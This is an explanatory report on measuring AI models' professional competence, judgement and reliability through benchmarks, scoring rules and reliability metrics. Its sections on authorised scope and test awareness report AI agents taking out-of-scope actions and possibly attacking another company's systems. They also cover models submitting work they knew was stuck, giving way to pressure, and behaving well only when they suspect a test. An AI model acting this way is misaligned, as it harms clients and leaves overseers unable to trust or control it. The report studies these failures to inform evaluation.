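|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 525 health conversations | Rubric score with partial credit, adjusted for length | 63.4% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own run, September 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 multi-step professional assignments | OpenAI's launch table doesn't give the rule | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
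| APEX-Agents, independent run | 452 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | Passing the task at the first attempt | 59.1% (Qwen4 Max) |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | 120 legal tasks | Meeting every criterion with no material hallucination | 13.1% (Muse Wonder Full) |

HealthBench Professional is one of OpenAI's medical tests. For the original HealthBench, physicians wrote the grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations. In the professional version, the model replies to a conversation and GPT-5.4 grades the reply. Scores are adjusted for length, which reduces the advantage of very long replies that happen to touch on more of the criteria.

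OpenAI's launch table lists Agents' Last Exam under computer use, not professional work. Astra scored 59.3%, Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6%. These scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The table labels another test, OSWorld 2.0, as giving partial credit but has no such label for Agents' Last Exam. It also doesn't name the people who wrote the exam's tasks. A customer would have to check the exam's own documentation to find out who wrote them and whether partial credit is given.

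More public detail is available about APEX-Agents, which covers the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI, created it. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes how industry professionals invented a project, filled a simulated workplace with its documents and wrote tasks that required those files, and how Mercor then ran the agents on the tasks. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* reports 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, in 33 simulated workplaces with an average of more than 160 files each. An agent therefore has to find the relevant documents first, which makes the test much more like the contract review than like a question with one file attached.

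*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents when it came out in January 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks at the first attempt. Qwen4 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* with 59.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 47.1%. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of the test with slightly fewer tasks, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of the increase. None of the top three models is a current flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic, possibly only because Artificial Analysis hasn't tested them.

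### What a score of 60% means for one task

Astra's 63.4% on HealthBench Professional and Qwen4 Max's 59.1% on APEX-Agents measure different things. The APEX figure is the share of tasks the model passed, so if the law firm's task were drawn at random from the test, the model would have about a three in five chance of passing it. The HealthBench figure is an average of partial marks, not the share of replies that were safe to send to a patient. Most replies could have been decent but incomplete, or some could have been excellent and others poor.

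Even the share of tasks a model passes can mislead, because it doesn't show how the chance of success varies between tasks. A model that scores 60% might pass the same three tasks in five every time and never pass the others. A firm that knew which tasks the model passes could then delegate those. Or the model might have a 60% chance of passing each task. Running the same tasks repeatedly would help to distinguish these cases.

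Some testers think partial credit is misleading for professional work, and Harvey, a legal software company, built its Legal Agent Benchmark on that view. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. The model gets credit only if it meets all 57. Harvey reasons that a deal memo catching eight of ten material risks isn't 80% useful, because one missed issue could ruin the transaction.

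Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* is an independent run of this benchmark on tasks that Harvey keeps private. Three AI judges mark each deliverable and check it against the source documents, and a material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. The top three models scored 13.1%, 10.0% and 9.4%. Claude Fable 5 led the previous version at its launch with 14.2%, but the two versions aren't directly comparable.

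A score of 13.1% sounds dreadful, but it is compatible with work that is mostly right. If a model had a 98% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, and the criteria were independent, it would meet all of them in only 32% of tasks:

0.98^57 ≈ 0.32

At 96.5% per criterion, the chance of meeting all 57 falls to 13%. Real criteria aren't independent, since a model that misreads one contract can fail several at once, and other tasks may have more or fewer than 57. Still, the calculation explains how a lawyer could try a model, find its work impressive, and then see it score 13% on a test like this.

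The more useful score depends on what happens to the deliverable. Partial credit gives a better idea of how much work is left if a lawyer is going to rewrite the memo. If a table of change-of-control clauses goes directly to the client, the all-or-nothing score is closer to what the client cares about.

### Checking the end state

For tasks that consist of actions in software, testers can check the final state of the software instead of relying on opinions. AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a test by the software company Zapier, gives agents 657 tasks in simulated copies of programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Slack. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether it made the required changes (objectives) and left alone the things it had to leave alone (guardrails). An agent that breaks a guardrail scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives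 it completed.

Checking the final result with a program is probably the most trustworthy kind of marking, because a customer record either has the right address in it or doesn't, and good formatting can't influence the result. It also penalises an agent for doing damage on the way to the right answer. But it only works when the testers can describe success as a condition that a program can check. A program could check that an agent wrote "no clause" in the correct cell for contract 312 and, if somebody already knew the right answer, whether "no clause" was correct. It couldn't check whether the advice to the client was sensible.

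Rubrics can cover advice, but they only include what their writers expected. A legal memo could meet every criterion and still contain an invented clause that nobody had thought to rule out. The hallucination check in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 is meant to catch such cases.

The AI judge often can't check the facts. In GDP.pdf, another test in the Artificial Analysis index, models answer questions about long professional documents. The judge sees the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. In AA-Briefcase's yes-or-no checks, the judge also never receives the cited source, so it is instructed to assess whether a citation is present, specific and well-formed. A precise reference to the wrong page could therefore pass.

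AI judges may also favour answers from related models. Artificial Analysis reports minimal self-preference among the three AI judges on its legal test, which come from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and it averages their verdicts to limit any bias. This finding is reassuring, but it covers only one panel on one test, and HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4 as its only judge.

### Counting false statements

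A hallucination rate depends on its definition and denominator, as in the Pieces case. AA-Omniscience v1.1, a current test of factual reliability, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business. An AI grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The main score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for incorrect ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. Unlike a plain accuracy score, it favors declining to answer over answering incorrectly.

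The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of holding back. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article about an earlier version of the company's tests, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of 100 questions, the model got 54 right, answered about 40 wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none to about six. Someone could therefore describe the same wrong answers as 88% to alarm a customer or 40% to reassure them.

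AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, not what it can find in a document, so neither figure predicts how often the model would misquote a contract. Two other tests are closer to professional work. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 includes a check that compares each deliverable with its source documents and counts the false statements per task by severity. MLCR-AA has 60 questions about long and fragmented medical records, and an answer passes only if at least two of three AI judges find that it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. A hospital considering AI for clinical documentation would learn more from MLCR-AA than from a general hallucination rate.

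OpenAI reports 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that concerns only what a model claims about its own capabilities. These figures are therefore less relevant to a deliverable than either of the other two results. OpenAI gives no results for rival models on this test.

Counting false statements would also be unlikely to catch the error in the factory memo, because the model quoted the $12 million correctly from the accounts. Its mistake was to use the figure for a purpose it didn't suit.

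### Legal research tools

Invented court cases have made lawyers particularly wary of AI, and some vendors responded by advertising research tools that draw on databases of real cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 legal questions and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. GPT-4 without such a database hallucinated more often.

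Besides invented cases, their definition of hallucination included answers that got the law wrong and answers that cited a real source for something it didn't support. The second problem is arguably worse for a busy lawyer, who might look up the case, see that it exists and stop there. The products have changed a great deal since then, so the rates are only of historical interest, but the definition is still good.

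The Stanford study didn't measure how often lawyers make the same mistakes, but Vals AI, an independent testing company, compared AI products with lawyers in an October 2025 legal research report. It gave about 200 questions to three specialist legal products, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without AI. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. This is decent evidence that AI could already compete with lawyers at answering self-contained research questions. However, the report didn't test LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products, and its score combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer. The scores aren't hallucination rates, so comparing them with the Stanford figures can't show that the tools got worse.

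### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests give the model everything it needs. Experts rated about 89% of the GDPval tasks as well-specified, and the prompts specify what to produce and where to look. Professionals often have to work this out themselves. When OpenAI shortened the prompts and removed some of that guidance, GPT-5 did worse.

The test files also differ from a customer's files. GDPval leaves out tasks that need personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten know-how. The workplaces in APEX-Agents are fictional, and AA-Briefcase mixes real, altered and synthetic documents. Real files are hard to obtain, since no law firm would publish its clients' contracts for AI testing. As a result, a model's score doesn't measure how well it handles the manufacturer's bad scans, or a side letter that exists only in somebody's email.

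These tests also don't involve much contact with other people. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication. Under GDPval-AA's instructions, the agent can't interact with the user and should make reasonable assumptions where necessary. In a contract review, a good junior lawyer would ask the partner whether "assignment" clauses count, but an agent taking this test can at best guess and mention the guess in its summary.

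Some scores may be too high because the model has seen the test before. Vidgen and colleagues published the APEX-Agents prompts, files, rubrics and model answers. That lets other researchers check the work, but the answers could also end up in the training data for later models. There is no evidence that this explains the rise from 24.0% to 59.1%, and models have improved on many other tests over the same period. Private tasks, such as those in Harvey LAB-AA, reduce the risk, but outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes.

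Mistakes in the tests are common enough to matter. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis rewrote questions that were ambiguous or had errors, dropped those that had become too easy, and removed 600 it had published earlier. The set shrank from 6,000 to 3,000 questions, and the company warns against comparing old scores with new ones. For GDPval-AA, the company had to repair some of the Office files before its software could open them.

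Finally, the tested system may not be the one the customer buys. Vals AI also runs Harvey's legal benchmark, using Harvey's own harness and grading with some changes, and states that its results aren't comparable with those from Artificial Analysis. A model would still appear under the same name in both tables. Results also depend on the effort setting. On GDPval-AA, Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1830 at its highest setting and 1753 at the next one down. Under the usual Elo formula, the higher setting would win about 61% of comparisons between the two. A firm that chose Fable 5.2 for its higher rating but ran it at the lower setting would be using a system that ranks four places lower.

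## How is professional judgement measured?

Judgement means choosing well where the instructions don't settle what to do, so it is hard to mark against an answer key. Suppose one of the 500 supplier contracts forbids the manufacturer to "transfer its interest, directly or indirectly" without consent. One experienced lawyer would list this as a change-of-control clause, while another would leave it out because the manufacturer itself transfers nothing when its owner sells the shares. Both are competent, so a test that marked either wrong would only measure agreement with whoever wrote the key.

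Sometimes the best response is to do something other than answer the question. If a contract refers to a side letter that isn't in the files, the model should ask for it. If a scan is illegible, the model should decline to interpret it. If the contract with the only supplier of an essential part expires next month, a good lawyer would warn the client, even though nobody asked about expiry dates.

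Testers get around the problem by building situations in which some kinds of behaviour are clearly better than others. They have done this for at least four parts of judgement:

| Behaviour | Example from the contract review | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Handling missing information | Asking for the side letter | How many gaps the agent asks about, and how many questions it wastes |
| Declining when unsure | Marking an illegible clause "needs a lawyer" | Points for right answers, minus a penalty for wrong ones |
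| Weighing evidence | Deciding how far an amendment changes the meaning of a clause | Agreement with the spread of opinion on an expert panel |
| Staying within scope | Leaving another client's folder closed | How often the agent exceeds its authority |

### Handling missing information

OpenAI's experiment with shortened GDPval prompts was an early test of this kind. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, and GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. The experiment dates from 2025, so its result is mainly of historical interest. GPT-5 also had to produce its deliverable in one go and couldn't ask for missing information, as a junior lawyer could ask a partner, so the experiment measured how well it guessed what was missing.

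*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents ask for information they need. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. They took 300 programming tasks and database queries and put three to five "blockers" into each, which are gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Some blockers are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others are ambiguous requests or contradictions, such as a question about northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

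The agent can ask a simulated human questions. A second AI model compares each question with the list of blockers and supplies the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, the agent learns only that its question was irrelevant. Most blockers become apparent after the agent has started work, as they often do in real projects. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database requests but not explore the databases, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

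Their score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the contract review has five such gaps, and the agent asks eight questions. Four are relevant, and together they resolve three of the gaps. Precision is 50%, recall is 60% and Ask-F1 is about 55%. If another agent resolves four gaps but only four of its fifty questions are relevant, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The formula therefore penalises an agent that asks the partner many irrelevant questions as well as one that never asks.

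The table shows how three models did. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in three attempts, so a customer who runs each task once should expect a lower pass rate.

| Model and task type | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
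| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The study's design makes the fall in pass rates steep. An agent fails a task if it leaves a single blocker unresolved, and the study included only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. Recall is a fairer measure of how often an agent notices a gap and asks about it, but it was also poor.

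The models also failed in different ways. OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing and continued with wrong assumptions. Opus 4.6 was better at detecting gaps, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway. In a contract table, a lawyer could then see a "no clause" entry with no sign that the agent had reason to doubt it.

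Tests from autumn 2026 cover stronger models. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) has agents do computer tasks for simulated users, who leave the most unsaid when they ask for information. On those requests, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 5%. This gives some independent support to OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at asking.

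However, asking didn't reliably improve the work. When an agent asked about a requirement the user had left out of an information task, it met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases (30%). Agents given the original request met the same requirements 61% of the time. The simulated user's answers were part of the problem, since 78% of them added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. Real clients do this too, though perhaps less often.

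An agent shouldn't ask about things it can find out for itself. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, distinguishes between details that an agent can infer from the user's history and details that only the user knows. Even the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the second kind. In the contract review, the agent could learn the firm's preferred table format from old files, but it would have to ask which suppliers the client intends to drop after the purchase.

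Tests that check only the result can miss cases where a model guesses correctly when it should have sought clarification. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which four models had selected the right item on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, at least two items were still plausible when the model chose, so its correct choice was a guess. An accuracy test would have marked all 78 runs correct.

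The timing of questions matters too. An agent reviewing contracts that waits until contract 250 to ask whether "assignment" clauses count may have to reread the previous 249. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models for 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks with information removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through the work on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

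A low rate of asking can be fine because some gaps are harmless. The same study distinguishes these from gaps that cause failure and gaps that lead to a valid result the user didn't want. A firm would want questions about only the last two kinds. The wording of a question also matters, but a simple count doesn't capture it. *AM-Bench* (2026) records only whether an agent asked for information, so "Please specify" gets the same label as a question about which company's transactions to find and where to save them.

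### Declining when unsure

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing information, and the agent has to decide whether to answer anyway. Many tests encourage it to guess by giving zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match that threshold.

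Under their rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should decline. At 95%, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer. At exactly 90%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

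The threshold sets how much worse an error is than a blank. For the office-plant contract, the firm might choose t = 0.5, where an error loses one point. For the only supplier of an essential part, it might choose t = 0.99, where an error loses 99 points and an agent that is 95% sure should leave the contract to a lawyer. AA-Omniscience, the factual test, similarly subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. Stating the threshold in the instructions also lets testers check whether the model becomes more cautious when the stakes rise.

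The rule only helps if the model is calibrated, meaning it can tell how likely it is to be right, because a model that is 99% sure of everything would never decline.

Professionals also have to refuse a request when they know it is wrong, even if the other person doesn't like the answer. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested this in simulated emergency-care conversations. Two doctors independently rated 95 conversations from 19 models and judged that the model gave way in 45.3% and 44.2% of them. Their close agreement suggests that experts can rate this part of judgement consistently, even though they disagree on much else.

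A panel of three AI judges agreed closely with the two doctors about when a model had given in. But the doctors found that the model had avoided the issue in 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations, while the AI judges found no avoidance and recorded more appropriate refusals than either doctor. A test that relies on AI judges could therefore count evasive replies as appropriate refusals. This is a serious weakness, because a patient who gets a vague reply may not realise that the answer is no.

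### Weighing evidence as experts do

Medical educators have long used script concordance testing to assess judgement on questions where experts disagree. The candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns a new fact and rates how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the treatment, usually on a five-point scale. Experienced doctors answer the same questions, and the candidate gets credit for each answer according to how many of the doctors gave it.

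For example, a patient has chest pain, and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then learns that the patient has just taken a long flight. On a panel of ten, six say that a clot is now more likely, three say much more likely, and one says the flight changes nothing. The usual scoring method divides the number of panelists who chose each answer by the number who chose the most popular one. "More likely" gets 1 point, "much more likely" gets 0.5, and "no change" gets about 0.17. An answer nobody on the panel chose gets nothing.

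In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave such a test to 155 people. Medical students averaged 51.6, residents (doctors training in the specialty) 71.2 and specialists 76.7. This rise with experience suggests that the test measures something doctors learn on the job. However, the researchers dropped 20 of the original 90 questions after analysing the answers, which may have widened the differences between the groups.

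McCoy and colleagues applied the method to language models. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten medical datasets, with results from 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 senior doctors for comparison. The version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. The reasoning models matched or beat students on several exams but fell short of senior residents and senior doctors.

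The models were also overconfident. They chose the ends of the scale too often and treated irrelevant new facts as relevant. An AI agent with this fault reviewing a contract might change its answer about whether the supplier can terminate because an amendment updated the supplier's postal address.

These models are now old, and newer work suggests that part of the problem has eased. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026) examined how models' estimates of a patient's risk changed as they received more evidence about the patient's breathing. Neutral facts did not change the estimates, and repeated information left them exactly the same in 97% of cases. But when the evidence was strong, bad news moved the estimates more than good news did. Caution might lead a doctor to act at a lower level of risk, but it doesn't justify overstating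 the risk.

Script concordance scores measure only agreement with the panel. If the whole panel shares a bad habit, a model without the habit loses marks. Some researchers also remove the spread of opinion that makes the method distinctive. *ER-Reason* (2025) built similar questions from real emergency-room notes, but had a third doctor settle disagreements between two others. It then marked answers against the resulting consensus, which is simpler but brings back a single correct answer for each question.

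On other tests of clinical reasoning, the same generation of models did much better than doctors. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases. An early version of o1 had scored only 58.2% on the script concordance questions. Both results can be right, because a model can be excellent at reaching a diagnosis and still react too strongly to each new fact. Performance also depends on how much information the model gets. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that were increasingly accurate when given comprehensive information but still weak at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking.

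The method would suit other professions. A law firm could ask ten partners to estimate how much each of several amendments to a contract changes the chance that the supplier can terminate it, then score the model's estimates against the spread of theirs. This would take each partner an hour or two, and might show that they disagree more than the firm expects.

### Staying within the authorised scope

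An agent can ask sensible questions and weigh evidence well but still do something nobody authorised. For example, if the missing side letter is probably in another client's folder, a diligent agent with access to that folder might open it to make the table more complete, and the firm would then have breached that client's confidence.

OpenAI's launch-post test measures this kind of behaviour in cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Impossible tasks are useful here because an agent that stays within its authority has to report failure. In a separate test, OpenAI checked whether Astra would try to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. Astra never tried, even when OpenAI had made the reviewer easy to evade and the task was otherwise impossible.

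The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got a much less reassuring result. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that pre-release Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, took unrequested out-of-scope actions in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra was much better than Sol on OpenAI's test and much worse on AISI's. Neither OpenAI's 0% nor AISI's 29.2% is an estimate of what a law firm would see. AISI's figure comes from a pre-release model without its safeguards, which customers don't get.

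Part of the difficulty is that people often don't state the scope. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs of an earlier cybersecurity evaluation and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and Sol took the other two in a single run. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't explicitly tell the agents how they could use the internet. AISI identifies this omission as a possible contributing cause. A good professional would have recognised the limit anyway, but a firm that wants an agent to stay out of other clients' folders should write that down and, better still, remove the agent's access to them.

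Good results for one version also don't guarantee good results for the next. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was less than a month after OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, and a customer choosing that model needs its own scope results, not those of September's GPT-6 Astra.

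### From built tests to daily work

OpenAI is fairly candid about the limits of a perfect score. Six days after the launch, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which of its tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training but behave less well elsewhere.

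One result in the system card is closer to ordinary work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a worthwhile improvement, but much smaller than the fall from 48% to zero in the other test. The two tests count different things, so the comparison is rough, but the simulation is probably the better guide to what a customer would notice after switching models.

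A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI looks for "metagaming", where the model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade or monitor it, and acknowledges that test awareness limits what it can conclude from its results. One commentator's critical review on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, goes further and suggests that some of the apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would also score 0%, so the score alone can't rule this out.

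Two benchmarks test whether a model asks questions, but HiL-Bench uses programming and database tasks, and PersonaCUABench uses simulated users. Neither includes a busy partner at a firm who answers only part of a question and is then unavailable.

### Judgement or style?

Another approach, used in GDPval, is to have experts compare whole deliverables and rely on them to recognise good judgement. They often can, but GDPval's graders also rewarded attractive formatting, and a confidently worded memo may read better than one that states several doubts. A model that stopped to ask for the side letter would have no finished deliverable to compare.

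A win rate also treats all losses alike, so an acceptable memo that lacks some helpful detail counts the same as a catastrophic error. Patwardhan and colleagues report that when other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic. The catastrophic category covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. A customer who cares about judgement should ask to see the worst failures as well as the win rate.

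Developers can reply that tests don't have to be perfect to be useful. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents likely attacked another AI company's systems. OpenAI designed its scope test in response. The test exposed the same kind of fault in Sol, but not in the next flagship model. Internal tests also led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could delegate anything to it.

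Tests can also help train better judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. The model became better at asking questions and passed more tasks. Training on database queries alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This is good evidence that models can learn when to ask, although the researchers tested it on only 30 new tasks of each type, none of which involved a contract.

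## How is reliability over many runs of the same work measured?

A law firm that delegates contract review to a model might run it on 500 contracts for one deal and thousands more for later clients. The firm needs to know whether the model will do the job equally well each time and how bad its failures will be. Reliability covers the consistency, robustness and predictability of a model's performance and the severity of its failures, none of which an average score measures.

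### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each get 90% of contracts right. One, the erratic model, has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any contract. The other, the steady model, always succeeds on the same 90% of contracts and always fails on the rest, perhaps because those contain scanned tables it can't read.

The usual way to tell them apart is pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds on the same task in all of k attempts. For the erratic model and eight attempts:

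pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

The steady model's pass^8 is 90%, because it passes the same nine tasks in ten every time. It is also easier to delegate to, because once the firm discovers that the model fails on scanned contracts, it can give those to a lawyer and the rest to the model. The firm can't divide the work this way with the erratic model, whose next error could be in any contract.

The erratic model's errors are easier to catch. The firm could run it twice on each contract and have a lawyer check those where the answers differ. If the errors are independent and the only possible answers are "clause" and "no clause", the runs will disagree on 18% of contracts and both be wrong on only 1%. Two runs of the steady model would always agree, including on the 10% of contracts it gets wrong, so the firm could find those errors only by comparing the model's answers with the right ones.

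Real models fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reports results for GPT-5, now an old model. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Sellers may prefer to quote pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is about 97%, but its pass^3, the probability that all three attempts succeed, is 34.3%. Pass@3 is relevant to a programmer who can test three attempts and keep the one that works, but less so to a firm that has three different contract tables and doesn't know which one to keep.

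Testers estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs, and their methods can give very different results. *AgentWorld* (2026) considers an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten runs, and only one contains no failures, so the paper puts pass^8 at 1/45, or 2.2%. The formula in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* raises the observed success rate to the power of k, which gives 0.8^8, or about 17%, for the same agent.

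The first method is right on average over many tests, while the second tends to overstate reliability. But with ten runs of a single task, the first method can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so the 2.2% is a poor forecast for the next eight users, although *AgentWorld* presents it as one. Averaging over many tasks gives a much steadier estimate.

Many published scores don't allow either calculation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, reports that researchers often publish only an average from a single run and rarely state how many runs they did. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on financial analysis, 62.5% of questions right on all five attempts, is an exception, but it doesn't determine the model's average accuracy. That could be anywhere from 62.5%, if the model never got the other questions right, to 92.5%, if it missed each of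 them only once.

### The Princeton framework

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the fullest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, drawing on how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat it.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
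|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs turn out the same way? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change? | Tool faults, changes in data formats and tools, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

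For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and call the share of successful runs p. They then average one quantity over all the tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic model scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task, so it averages 0.64. The steady model averages 1 because it scores 1 on every task, including the ones it always fails. A model that failed every task would also average 1, so this score is informative only alongside the accuracy score.

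Running each task only a few times makes an erratic model look more reliable than it is, because the model can pass every run of a task by luck. With five runs per task, the erratic model's expected score would be about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

The other consistency metrics measure whether the agent takes the same steps and uses similar resources on each run. An agent that takes different steps each time is harder to audit, even if the table is correct. Rabanser and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the small units of text a model processes) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make budgeting very difficult.

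Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. Suppose a model classifies 80% of contracts correctly when a partner writes "List every contract that needs the supplier's consent", and 72% when she writes "Which contracts require consent from the supplier?" Its robustness to rewording would be 0.9. The two instructions mean the same thing, so the partner would have no reason to expect worse results from the second.

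The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4%, though few hospitals would consider the two equally acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but the separate safety score also relies on an average and can hide some of them too.

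*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) builds on these measures but doesn't combine them into a single score. It also recommends that testers set minimum scores before the runs begin, so that nobody can choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence estimates can help a firm decide which contracts a lawyer should check and when the model should decline to answer. Their usefulness depends on both calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and discrimination, which is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

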